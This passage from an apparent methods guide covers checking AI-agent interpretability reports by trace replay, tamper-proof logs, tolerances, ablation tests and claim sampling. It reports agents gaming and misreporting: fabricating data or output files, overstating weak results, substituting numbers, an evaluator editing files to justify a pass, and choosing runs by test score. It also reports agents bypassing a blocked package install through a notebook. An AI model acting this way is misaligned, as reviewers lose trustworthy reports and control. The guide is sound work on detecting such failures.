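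Wang and colleagues made such a judgement call when they chose which sentences to average over for their ablations. A script that averages over the wrong sentences also runs without error. An agent or an automatic checker could not work out which sentences to use from an instruction like "ablate the head and report the logit difference". A person has to make such choices in a new experiment, because no referee has settled them in advance as one would for a competition problem.

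An automatic checker may pass work that a person would reject. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reviewed successful runs on its longest software tasks, those of more than eight hours, and found that at least 16% of the successes were illegitimate. The figure comes from software rather than interpretability, but those tasks had automatic scoring, which most mechanism claims lack.

Later work can sometimes catch what a review misses. Bowkis and colleagues accept that this happens in most fields but argue that alignment research can't count on it, because an over-optimistic safety assessment might lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone notices the mistake. Researchers also tend to investigate disappointing results and leave pleasing ones alone, so a false circuit that fits expectations may go unexamined for a long time.

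### A fast test and a slow reviewer

All of the ratings in the table count a machine's steps and leave out the time a person needs to check whether a test is the right one. Suppose an ablation script runs in 40 seconds, and a reviewer needs two hours to work out that the agent averaged over the wrong sentences. A computer ten times as fast would save 36 seconds, or about half a percent of the total time.

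The standard measures also need this kind of scrutiny. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* argues that the formulas for faithfulness, completeness and minimality, the three criteria Wang and colleagues used to judge their circuit, can give counterintuitive results even though the criteria sound sensible in words. A reviewer can confirm the arithmetic by recomputing a faithfulness score, but has to know what kinds of circuits the formula scores highly to judge whether the score supports the claim.

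People who discover a circuit learn along the way why a test is the right one, but a reviewer who receives only the finished script has to work that out. If an agent discovered the circuit, no person has done this yet, so some of the human work of discovery shifts to the reviewer. For records and simple causal claims, this is little work. For a role claim such as "tracks the subject", designing the right swaps was much of the original research, and a reviewer who starts without that knowledge may spend nearly as long on it as a human discoverer would.

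Checking gets easier with practice. A reviewer who has learned why a head's output should be replaced with its average over sentences with three different names can apply that to later reports about completing sentences with names. It helps little with a report on how Llama-3-8B adds three numbers, because the reviewer has to work out a new fair replacement for a head's output.

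## Replaying the logged experiments

The invented report contains 40 records, such as "Ablating the head lowered the logit difference by 1.2". A reviewer can check them most directly by replay, which means rerunning the agent's saved code with the saved settings and comparing the new output with the reported number. Replay requires the agent's trace, which is also useful to a reviewer who doesn't rerun the code.

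### How much a trace helps

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how well a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, finds faults in research projects from the paper alone and from the paper with its logs and code. They assembled 200 cases for each of four faults, using projects from Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out research and write the paper. Half the cases in each set contained the fault.

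| Fault | Accuracy with paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Test data leaking into training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misused metric | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Reporting only runs that did well on the test data | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Checking the paper alone worked little better than guessing, which would score 50%. Adding the logs and code raised the share of faults caught from 47.0% to 78.3% and cut false alarms on sound projects from 44.3% to 30.0%. The F1 score, which combines the share of faults caught with the share of alarms that are correct, rose from 0.48 to 0.75. The improvement in catching leaked data may not carry over to real projects, because the team planted those faults by hand and edited the logs to match.

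In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) found a larger difference when they tested their own research agent. They altered 25 of 50 claims from the agent to make its results look better. A language model auditor reached an F1 score of 0.965 with the trace and 0.268 without it. Auditors did worse on traces from two other agents, where the evidence was harder to find. One altered report omitted a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three audits missed the omission because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments.

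Queen and colleagues also gave eight people an hour to find errors planted in a paper. The four who had only the paper and code found 0.25 planted errors each on average, while the four who also had the trace and an AI assistant to search it found 3.50. The groups were tiny, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the trace from that of the assistant.

### What the trace must contain

In *ReproBridge*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) had people rerun published machine-learning experiments and required a link from every score to the code, edits, environment, hardware, settings, seeds and raw outputs behind it. A trace of an interpretability experiment also has to record exactly where the agent intervened.

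| Item | What to record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version of the weights and numerical precision | The reviewer tests a different model with the same name |
| Data and prompts | The files themselves, including the sentences used for averages | The reviewer ablates with a different average |
| Seeds | The number that fixes each series of random choices | The code draws different sentences |
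| Intervention | Component, token position and replacement value | "Ablated the head" could mean at every token or only at the last one |
| Code and environment | Code version, later edits, installed packages, hardware | The code crashes or uses different default settings |
| Raw outputs | The result for each prompt, before averaging | Two unusual prompts could account for the whole effect |
| Failed and abandoned runs | Everything the agent started, and why it stopped | One success looks like the only attempt |
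| Timestamps | Start and end of each run, last change to each file | A number could be older than the run that supposedly produced it |

Human researchers usually leave failed attempts out of their papers. *MechEvalAgent* (Bai, Holtzman and Tan, 2025) argues that agents should include them, because they show whether an agent revised its hypothesis when the evidence went against it.

The reviewer replays the agent's code rather than rerunning the agent, because the agent might choose different experiments the second time. If the code calls a language model, for example to describe features, the trace should include the model's outputs, since the provider may later change or withdraw the model.

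### Who should write the log

An agent that writes its own log can make the log agree with the report. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested an automatic check that traced each reported number to its source. The test used 74 small packages, each containing a program, a log, a results file and a report. The check caught all 49 packages in which Dong had planted a disagreement between the files. It caught none of the other 25, in which Dong had written the same wrong value into the log, the results and the report. Rerunning the program can expose such a value, because the program still computes the right one.

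The software that executes the code should therefore write the log and store it where the agent can't change it. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, make the same argument about human authors, who control what the usual logging tools record and share. They propose an independent service that records every run, including failed and interrupted ones, and signs each record with a key that the author doesn't hold.

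Such records rely on hashes, which are short strings computed from a file's contents. Changing a single character of the file changes its hash. If the service stores the hash when a run ends, a reviewer can recompute it months later to check whether the file has changed. This doesn't help if the agent can rewrite both the file and the stored hash, or if the file was false when the service recorded it. Keita and Homan also concede that their service can't detect runs made outside it.

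Timestamps can reveal problems that comparing numbers misses. Wang, Meng and colleagues describe an agent that had to measure how long one round of training took. It measured 32.5 seconds on part of the data but reported 206 seconds, its projection for the full dataset. Both values were within the tolerance for that task. The auditors found the substitution in the execution records, which included files edited after the program had finished.

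Scribe, Goodfire's notebook tool, puts a timestamp in each notebook's name. But a notebook alone is an incomplete trace, because it keeps variables in memory and a result can depend on code that the agent has since changed or deleted. A transcript of every message and tool call preserves the original code. Goodfire has also seen agents that were blocked from installing packages at the command line try to install them through the notebook. The list of packages should therefore come from the environment after the run, not from the agent's setup instructions.

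### Running the replay

1. Copy the trace to a clean machine and make the agent's files read-only. This matters if another agent does the replay: in early tests by Bai and colleagues, the evaluating agent sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass.
2. Install the recorded packages. Download the model and data from their original sources, and compare their hashes with those in the trace.
3. Write down the tolerance, the largest difference that will still count as a match.
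4. Run the code from the top, in order, with the recorded seeds.
5. Compare the raw outputs first and then the averages.
6. Trace every number in the report to the notebook cell or log line that produced it, checking its sign, its unit and the number of examples behind it.

Software can do much of the last step. *VeriLoop*, a tool by Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), looks up a report's decimals in the logs and flags any that are missing or have changed sign. It also scans the code for invented data and hard-coded results. In milliseconds, it blocked five of seven faulty projects, though one for a reason unrelated to its error. It also blocked two of nine sound projects. In one of these, the report correctly described a logged value of −1.4598 as "1.4598 percentage points below". A person still has to read the flags. The tool may also do worse on new projects, because the team could see these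 ones while finishing it.

Most of the human effort usually goes into the second step. Wang, Meng and colleagues had people try to reproduce 1,463 results from 36 machine-learning papers. The people matched 70.3% of the published scores. For another 12.5%, the code ran but gave numbers incompatible with the published ones. Missing files, package conflicts or broken code prevented 12.7% from being reproduced, and the rest needed too much computation or access to restricted resources.

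In a separate test on 45 research packages, the team gave an agent repaired code, setup instructions, launch scripts and a guide. This cut its median session from 33 minutes to 14 and the cost of each successful replay from $8.43 to $4.34. Preparing such material for the 36 papers had cost about $140 per paper, so it saves money only if several people replay the work. An agent that documents its setup as it works should be able to avoid much of that cost.

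### Why the same code can give different numbers

Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. On a machine that keeps only three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. But if it adds the two 4s first, it then adds 8 to 1,000 and gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

GPUs, the chips that run most neural networks, split long sums among many parallel threads. The order in which they combine the parts can depend on scheduling, the routine the software selects and the batch size, which is the number of inputs processed together (*Stochastic CHAOS*, 2026). *The Token Not Taken* (2026) adds that a routine can give identical results at one batch size and different results at another. Fixing the seed doesn't prevent this, because a seed controls random choices and doesn't affect the rounding differences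 that come from adding in a different order.

The differences usually affect only the last few stored digits, so they should rarely change a logit difference averaged over 100 prompts and printed to one decimal place. They matter more when two tokens have almost the same score, because rounding can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may then differ. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites measurements in which accuracy on a mathematics test varied by up to 9% across 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, even though the model always chose the highest-scoring token. Rounding could also affect a circuit search that keeps every head whose effect exceeds a cut-off, by pushing a borderline head in or out. The reviewer should therefore compare the measured effects as well as the lists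 of heads.

Using the same type of GPU, batch size and precision removes most of the variation. Storing numbers in 32 bits instead of 16 also reduces it, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). Special routines can remove the effect of batch size, but they slow matrix multiplication by about 20%, and their results still depend on the type of chip.

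### Setting the tolerance

Reviewers in other fields have used very different tolerances. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) investigated a reproduced estimate further only if it differed from the published one by both more than 10% and more than half a unit in the last printed decimal. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), one set of coefficients matched to within 5 × 10⁻⁷.

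A 10% margin would have hidden a real fault in an interpretability report. Bai and colleagues describe an agent that studied how a model predicts acronyms and reported a correlation of 0.66 as a measure of its circuit. Their evaluator got 0.72, a difference of about 9%, because the agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so. An exact replay would also have missed this, since the agent's code contained the limit. The evaluator noticed the difference because it followed the written instructions, which called for the full dataset.

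Wang, Meng and colleagues base the tolerance on five reference runs. If the runs have mean m and standard deviation s, a new result counts as a match when it differs from m by no more than

r = max(2.78 × s × √(1 + 1/5), 0.01 × |m|)

The factor 2.78 comes from the t-distribution for five runs and a 95% interval, and the 1/5 allows for uncertainty in the mean. The second term sets a minimum tolerance of 1%. Suppose five runs of the ablation lower the logit difference by 1.19, 1.20, 1.20, 1.20 and 1.21. Then s is about 0.007 and r about 0.02, so a replay should give a result between 1.18 and 1.22.

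The reference runs should vary only what the reviewer can't hold fixed, such as the type of GPU. If they also sample new sentences, the interval will be wider and could hide a misreported number. Effects near zero need a separate absolute tolerance, because a 1% relative tolerance is too strict for them. The absolute tolerance can also be too loose. Dong's reruns missed four planted faults because the default absolute tolerance in a standard comparison function was larger than the errors.

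### What a replay exposes and what it repeats

Reviewers can find many false numbers by checking the stored logs, without running anything. In *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues had a coding agent check 6,978 claims in 144 AI-generated papers. It verified 50.0% of them, could not settle 28.8%, and classed 21.2% as fabrications, which here means any mismatch between a paper and its code, data or results, including bugs. In 206 cases the procedure matched the paper but the reported result was false. Of these false results, 85.9% contradicted the stored logs, and only 10.2% were found by rerunning the code. A reviewer with little time should therefore start with the logs. The fabrication rate ranged from 53.6% of claims in one source to 0.4% for FARS, a system from 2026, so the average is a poor guide to current agents.

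A log written by the execution environment also helps people detect claimed experiments that never took place, because the log contains no matching run. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) confirmed ten responses in which a model falsely stated that it had run a computation. It did not estimate how common this is.

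Goodfire describes three habits of its research agents that replay handles less well. The first is using synthetic data when they can't get the real data. One agent that couldn't download a dataset proposed to draw the trend it expected. Luo and colleagues saw something similar after they secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in a dataset, which should have kept accuracy to about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy in three of 20 runs. It had often used only part of the data or generated its own, and its papers did not always mention this. *PRBench* (2026) found that agents reproducing physics papers sometimes fabricated output files after their code failed, although their instructions forbade it. Rerunning a script that invents its data can reproduce the same number, so the reviewer should download the data independently.

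Goodfire's agents also described weak results too favorably. One called an F1 score of 0.5 "meaningful signal", although random guessing achieves that when half the cases are positive. An agent that Bai and colleagues evaluated tried to replicate the IOI circuit and concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although its circuit had scored −4.2% of the full model's performance. Replaying the experiments reproduces numbers like these but doesn't show that they were misdescribed, so the reviewer has to compare each sentence with the result it describes. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) documents a single case in which a model combined accurate tables with false statements about the study they came from, and admitted the fabrications when confronted.

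The third habit is mistaking bugs for breakthroughs, for example by accepting 100% accuracy at face value, and a replay repeats the bug. Yang and colleagues found a script that divided by the wrong sample size, which made every error figure in the report wrong. The script ran without an error message and passed their automatic checks. Recalculating one figure by hand from the raw outputs would have exposed the mistake.

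Replay can't detect selection among runs either, since the chosen run may be genuine. Luo and colleagues gave The AI Scientist v2 sets of five candidate projects and swapped their test scores, so that the project with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. The system selected that project in 49% of 200 trials, compared with none when the scores were in their original order. The selected project's test score would replay correctly, and a checker could see how the system had chosen it only from the record of the other four.

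Replaying the experiments also won't reveal a poor baseline. If the agent in the invented report had averaged over the wrong sentences for its ablations, all 40 records could still match to the last digit.

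## Testing a causal claim with a new experiment

Replaying an experiment repeats any mistake in its design, so a reviewer who doubts the design has to run a new experiment. Suppose the invented report claims that head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, one of the name movers, helps the model choose "Mary". Before testing this, the reviewer has to make five choices, each of which can change the verdict: the sentences, the value that will replace the head's output, the measure of the effect, the components to compare the head with, and the result that would count against the claim.

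### Fresh sentences

Agents often identify an important attention head by testing many heads and reporting the one with the largest measured effect, but the size of that effect is partly luck. If none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had any effect and each measurement had a standard error of 0.1, the largest measured effect would still average about 0.26. If the same head were tested again on new sentences, its measured effect would average zero.

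Careful studies therefore use one set of data to find a circuit and another to test it. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, identified circuits with 1,000 examples of each task and measured the circuits' effects on 200 others. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied errors in models' mathematics where a single plus or minus sign is wrong. They used 1,000 worked solutions to choose which layers to test, then ran the tests on 2,253 new ones.

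The new sentences also need the right mix of name orders. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* that the IOI circuit reproduces more of the model's logit difference when the giver's name comes first ("When John and Mary went…") than when it comes second. A reviewer who used only one order could get a different score from the agent's even if neither made an error.

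### What the ablation removes

Setting a head's output to zero removes everything it contributes, including any signal that a name should come next. The three-name average that Wang and colleagues used keeps that signal. Resample ablation, which is activation patching from a single altered sentence, can add false information. Miller and colleagues compared averaging with resampling in a model that names an athlete's sport from three options. The model was right about a third of the time, the rate expected by chance, when they replaced everything in it with averages, but it was never right when they inserted values computed for an athlete who plays a different sport.

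Zeroing can even strengthen the signal it is supposed to remove. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how four models judge statements true or false, using pairs of statements that differ in one fact. They express any replacement value v as a dose:

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here m is the midpoint of a unit's activations on the two statements, and Δ is its activation on the other statement minus its activation on the current one. A dose of 1 leaves the unit unchanged, 0 removes the true-or-false signal, and −1 reverses it. Suppose a unit's activation is 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, so the midpoint is 3. Replacing either value with 3 gives a dose of 0. Replacing either value with 0 gives a dose of −3 on the true statement, which reverses and triples the signal, and +3 on the false statement, which triples the signal without reversing it.

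A reviewer should choose the kind of ablation to suit the claim. Testing whether a head helps choose between names requires the three-name average, though zeroing may be better for testing whether the head also helps the model expect a name. Repeating the test with a second kind of ablation is a useful check, and some findings hold whichever kind is used. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes heads that let a model infer from examples that every sum is one too high. Ablating those heads returned the model to ordinary addition on every problem, with all three kinds of ablation tested.

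### How the score changes with the method

Wang and colleagues gave the IOI circuit a faithfulness of 87%. Miller and colleagues measured the same circuit in other reasonable ways:

- Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads raised the score. With the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model does.
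- Resample ablation gave lower scores than averages did.
- Ablating at every token position, instead of only those outside the circuit's specified positions, lowered the score again.

Some combinations of methods produced scores below 0%, meaning the circuit gave the wrong name a higher probability than the correct one. Seven earlier circuit studies had each used a different combination, so their scores are hard to compare.

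The score also depends on whether you average before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4.0 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 0.5. Averaging first gives 1.75 / 2.05, or 85%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 500%, which average 288%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. The second method gives the IOI circuit a substantially higher score, and on a few sentences the circuit recovers tens of thousands of percent of the logit difference. A reviewer should therefore look at the individual results as well as the average.

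The output measure can also hide an effect. If an ablation lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 1.0 on every sentence, the model still chooses the right name every time, so its accuracy stays at 100%.

More recent measures have not resolved this. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of ranking components for a grammar task in the model Qwen3-1.7B. The first ranking recovered the behaviour with very small circuits, while the second needed larger circuits and then overshot the full model. The second scored higher on a standard summary measure that rewards overshooting (1.01 to 0.94), but the first scored higher on the paper's own measure, which gives small circuits more weight (0.76 to 0.59).

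### Comparing the head with other components

Removing almost any part of a network does some damage, so the reviewer needs to know how much damage removing an ordinary part does. To find out, the reviewer can pick 19 other heads at random and ablate each in the same way. If the head named in the claim were no different from them, it would have the largest effect of the 20 only 5% of the time.

A whole circuit should be compared with random sets of the same size and the same mix of heads and MLP layers. This test is often easy to pass. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections, and every circuit beat all 100. Li and Subramani also tried a harder comparison, ablating the circuits of other tasks. For circuits made of attention heads and MLP layers, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage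 points more than ablating other tasks' circuits did. With a second method of finding circuits, the gap was 5.4 points. Many of these circuits consisted largely of parts that the model uses for every task, which a comparison with random sets would not have revealed.

Reviewers should also test a circuit both by removing it and by running it alone. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), random heads in a small Llama model did about as well as the proposed circuit when researchers zeroed everything else, but removing the random heads did much less damage than removing the circuit.

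### Writing the prediction down first

An ablation test has at least 24 versions, because there are three kinds of ablation, two levels (heads or connections), two choices of token positions and two ways of averaging. A reviewer who runs several and reports one can make the same mistake as an agent that reports only its successful runs. A reviewer can avoid this by recording the method and the pass mark before running the test. For the name mover, the reviewer might write: "On 100 new sentences, half in each name order, replacing the head's output with its three-name average will lower the logit difference by more than doing the same to any of 19 random heads."

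*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that cheap experiments make it easier to keep trying versions until one works, and that readers can't see the failures. This is its reply to Horton and colleagues, who see little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. The reply seems right for ablations, which can cost far less than a dollar. Agarwal and colleagues recorded their predictions and pass marks in a version-control system before looking at the held-out data. Of 29 checks, 23 passed, and they reported the six that failed.

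### Statistical tests for a whole circuit

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned the requirements for a good circuit into three strict tests. Each test starts with a null hypothesis, an assumption that stands unless the data make it implausible. The researchers rejected this assumption when the p-value, the probability of results at least as extreme as those observed if the assumption were true, was below 0.05.

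The equivalence test checks whether the circuit performs as well as the full model. The researchers count how often the circuit beats the model, and the null hypothesis is that it does so on 40% to 60% of inputs.

The independence test checks whether anything useful remains after the circuit is gone. Its null hypothesis is that the scores of the remaining network are unrelated to those of the full model. Shi and colleagues test this by permutation:

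1. Score the full model and the remaining network on every input, and measure how strongly the two lists are related. Their measure, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, also picks up relationships that are not straight lines.
2. Shuffle one list, so that the scores no longer belong to the same inputs, and measure again.
3. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a stronger relationship than the real pairing.

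The minimality test checks for unnecessary connections. The researchers add random paths to the circuit, assume the connections in them are useless, and measure how much the score changes when they remove one. For each connection in the original circuit, the null hypothesis is that removing it changes the score more than removing a useless one does at least 90% of the time. The circuit fails if they reject this hypothesis for even one connection.

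Testing many connections makes a false alarm likely. With 50 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. Shi and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with 50 connections each p-value must be below 0.001.

The researchers applied the tests to six published circuits. They knew the right answer for two of them, because those came from programs compiled into transformers. The induction circuit continues repeated text, the docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in a description of Python code, and the greater-than circuit completes a range of years with a later year.

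| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (toy model) | Fail: beats the model on 3% of inputs | Pass (p = 0.67) | Pass |
| IOI (GPT-2 small) | Fail: 24% | Fail (p = 0.01) | Fail |
| Greater-than (GPT-2 small) | Fail: 7% | Fail (p < 0.001) | Fail |
| Docstring (toy model) | Fail: 10% | Fail (p = 0.01) | Conflicting results |

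The paper's main results list the docstring circuit as passing the minimality test, but the appendix lists it as failing and reports that fewer than half of the circuit's connections differ significantly from useless ones.

A useful circuit can fail these tests. A circuit that reproduces 87% of the model's logit difference will score below the model on most inputs, and so fail the equivalence test, even if its heads account for most of the model's performance on the task. Passing can also mean little, because a circuit passes when the data are too weak to reject the null hypothesis. A circuit that beat the model on 24 of 100 inputs would clearly fail the equivalence test, but one that beat it on 2 of 10 would pass, with a p-value of about 0.18. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests pass a bad circuit, so a reviewer should be wary of a pass based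 on a few dozen sentences.

Their more flexible tests compare a circuit with 100 random ones, and at their settings the circuit must beat at least 96 to pass. The IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so neither is an arbitrary piece of the network. Yet about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections, and half of the greater-than circuit's, could be removed without much loss of faithfulness.

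### A "previous-token head" on 150 passages

Role claims need the same care. Haklay and colleagues found that the "previous-token head" in Pythia-160M attended most to the previous token in 42% of passages, or 63 of 150. If the passages are a random sample of ordinary text, the 95% interval for the true share is

0.42 ± 1.96 × √(0.42 × 0.58 / 150) = 0.42 ± 0.079

or about 34% to 50%. This rules out the claim that the head nearly always attends most to the previous token. It also counts against "usually", though only just, since the upper end of the interval is 49.9%. Halving the width of the interval would take about 600 passages.

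Several weaker claims could still be true. The researchers who named the head described it in the IOI task, and it may behave more consistently on those sentences than on ordinary text. The head may also still attend disproportionately to the previous token. If its attention fell at random on one of 100 earlier tokens, it would land on the previous one only 1% of the time. It is easy to check whether 42% is high for a head in this model, because the same 150 passes can record the attention of all 144 heads.

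The test also doesn't show what the model does with the information. To check this, the reviewer could patch in the head's output from a sentence with a different word just before the position being tested, then from one with a different word further back. If the head's function is to pass on the previous token, the first patch should change the model's output more.

### Backup components

An attention head that matters can fail a fair ablation test because backup heads compensate when it is removed. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives a simple example. A head adds 0.5 directly to the correct token's score, but ablating it lowers the final score by only 0.2, so later parts of the network have restored about 0.3. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that entire attention layers can also compensate for one another.

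Ablation alone can be misleading, as the IOI circuit shows. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues scored the heads this way, the backup name movers seemed more important (0.74) than the name movers (0.14). They compare this to two children throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later, so the bottle breaks even without Suzy's throw. If Billy's rock is made to miss, the bottle breaks only if Suzy throws. Similarly, later heads can be held at their normal values during the ablation so that they can't compensate. With this change, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

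A reviewer can use the same method when a supposedly important head fails a test. If ablating the head has a much larger effect with later heads held fixed, the head matters and something is compensating for it. The reviewer can also check for compensation by ablating the head together with its suspected backups. Neither method fully solves the problem, and holding all later heads fixed gave worse overall rankings in GPT-2 and Llama.

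Calling a part a "backup" is a claim about its role, and it may be wrong. Wang and colleagues saw the backup name movers as reserves, and suggested that training with randomly disabled parts (dropout) had taught the model to cope with damage. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensating parts oppose the main signal all the time, and that ablation only removes this opposition. Weakening a head's signal in steps can separate the two explanations, which removing the head completely can't do. As the signal weakens, a reserve part's response should stay level and then rise, while the response of a part that constantly opposes the signal should follow a straight line. In the four models that judge statements, lines fitted to the results at three levels of weakening predicted the results at other levels fairly well. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten testable heads followed such a line, and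 all seven opposed the main signal.

### Why a correlation with the answer is not enough

Heads can also look important without affecting the answer. A head's output may vary with the correct name because the head responds to the same words as the heads that determine the name, even if no later part of the network uses that output. Ahmad and colleagues searched the weights of their four models for units that promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false". In each model, they identified one or two of these units as the main carriers of the verdict. Some of the others had no effect on the verdict, and some worked against it. An agent that named units by the words they promote would have given many of them the wrong role.

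Knowing where a model makes a decision may not be enough to control its answer. Agarwal and colleagues found that all five models they tested settled on the plus or minus sign mostly in the last quarter of their layers. In one set of calculus problems, subtracting a single pattern of activity flipped 13 of 14 wrong minus signs for Llama-3.3-70B. It flipped almost none for Phi-4, which spreads the decision over about 15 layers. A report could correctly locate the decision in Phi-4 and still be wrong that a change there would correct the sign.

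### What a new test costs

These are rough estimates for GPT-2 small, with 100 sentences per test unless stated otherwise and a reviewer who already has working code.

| Test | Forward passes | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| One head, one kind of ablation, with a written prediction | 300 | 20 minutes |
| Two more kinds of ablation | 200 more | 10 minutes more |
| Comparison with 19 random heads | 1,900 more | 5 minutes more |
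| Backup check, with later heads held fixed and with suspected backups removed | 200 more | 25 minutes more |
| Attention check on 150 passages | 150 | 30 minutes |
| Shi and colleagues' three tests on a circuit | About 2 million, nearly all for minimality | Half a day the first time |

The 300 passes in the first row are 100 normal runs, 100 runs on three-name sentences to compute the average, and 100 runs with the head ablated. Computation grows quickly with model size. Vaidyanathan and colleagues took 97 minutes to test every head in Llama-3.1-8B one at a time on their slowest task. Human time should grow much less, since the reviewer spends most of it choosing the right replacement value and deciding what would count as a failure. The first four tests together take about an hour, so a reviewer would need more than a working week to test all 50 causal claims in the invented report this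 way.

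## Choosing how many claims to check

Testing all 120 claims in the invented report takes so long that a reviewer will usually test only some of them and infer something about the rest. If the reviewer picks claims at random and they all pass, a short calculation shows how strongly that result supports the untested claims.

### What a clean sample shows

Suppose a fraction p of an agent's claims is false, and a reviewer draws claims at random from a very long stream of its reports. Each draw picks a true claim with probability 1 − p, so the chance that n draws miss every false claim is

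(1 − p)ⁿ

If 5% of claims are false, ten checks will find no false claims 60% of the time, and 59 checks will find none 4.8% of the time. So if 59 checks find nothing wrong, the reviewer can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%.

If n checks find no errors, the error rate p is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This rule of thumb comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms, which gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* for surgeons who report no complications in more than 30 patients. A surgeon with 60 trouble-free operations could still have a true complication rate of nearly 5%.

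A single report needs fewer checks because it contains a limited number of claims, and each true claim the reviewer sets aside leaves the false ones more concentrated among the rest. Suppose 6 of the 120 claims are false and the reviewer checks 47. The sample misses all six only if they are all among the 73 unchecked claims. The first is there with probability 73/120, the second with probability 72/119, and so on:

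(73 × 72 × 71 × 70 × 69 × 68) / (120 × 119 × 118 × 117 × 116 × 115) ≈ 0.047

If D of N claims are false, the probability that a random sample of n claims contains no false ones is C(N − D, n) / C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For 120 claims of which 6 are false, this probability is 0.051 with 46 checks and 0.047 with 47. So 47 is the smallest sample that, if every claim in it is true, gives 95% confidence that fewer than 6 of the 120 are false.

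Checks can also be wrong. If a check catches a false claim only 80% of the time, a 5% error rate looks like 4%, and the reviewer needs 74 clean checks instead of 59.

| What the reviewer wants to rule out, with 95% confidence | Clean checks needed | If each check catches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% or more false, in an unlimited stream | 59 | 74 |
| 1% or more false, in an unlimited stream | 299 | 373 |
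| 6 or more false out of 120 | 47 | 59 |
| 2 or more false out of 120 | 93 | 117 |
| Any false claim out of 120 | 114 | Impossible |

The last entry is impossible because even a reviewer who checked all 120 claims would miss a single false one 20% of the time.

The share of passing reports that are good depends on how many reports were bad to begin with, so a 95% confidence level does not guarantee that 95% of them are good. If 90 of 100 reports contain six false claims each and the other ten contain none, about four bad reports and all ten good ones would pass the 47-claim check, so about 30% of the reports that passed would be bad. The check can also fail an acceptable report. A report with three false claims is within the limit, but it would pass only 22% of the time, when the sample of 47 includes none of the three.

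Financial auditors face the same trade-off. *AS 2315*, a sampling standard from the PCAOB, which regulates auditors of public companies in the United States, gives the example of an auditor who will tolerate a 5% failure rate in a company's controls. Finding no failures in a sample of 60 items may be enough to conclude that the rate is tolerable. Finding two may not be, even though 2 in 60 is only 3.3%. This caution is reasonable because a true rate of 5% would produce two or fewer failures 42% of the time.

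### Checking every load-bearing claim

Checking a random sample of 47 claims can limit how many of the 120 are likely to be false, but it can easily miss a particular false claim. If a single load-bearing claim is false, the sample misses it with probability 73/120, or 61%. The reviewer should therefore check all 20 load-bearing claims and sample only from the other 100. Under a similar PCAOB rule, auditors should individually examine any item for which they can't justify the risk of leaving it out, such as one large enough to distort the accounts by itself.

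If all 20 load-bearing claims are true, the reviewer needs to check 39 of the other 100 and find them all true to rule out six or more false claims. That makes 59 checks, 12 more than the purely random sample.

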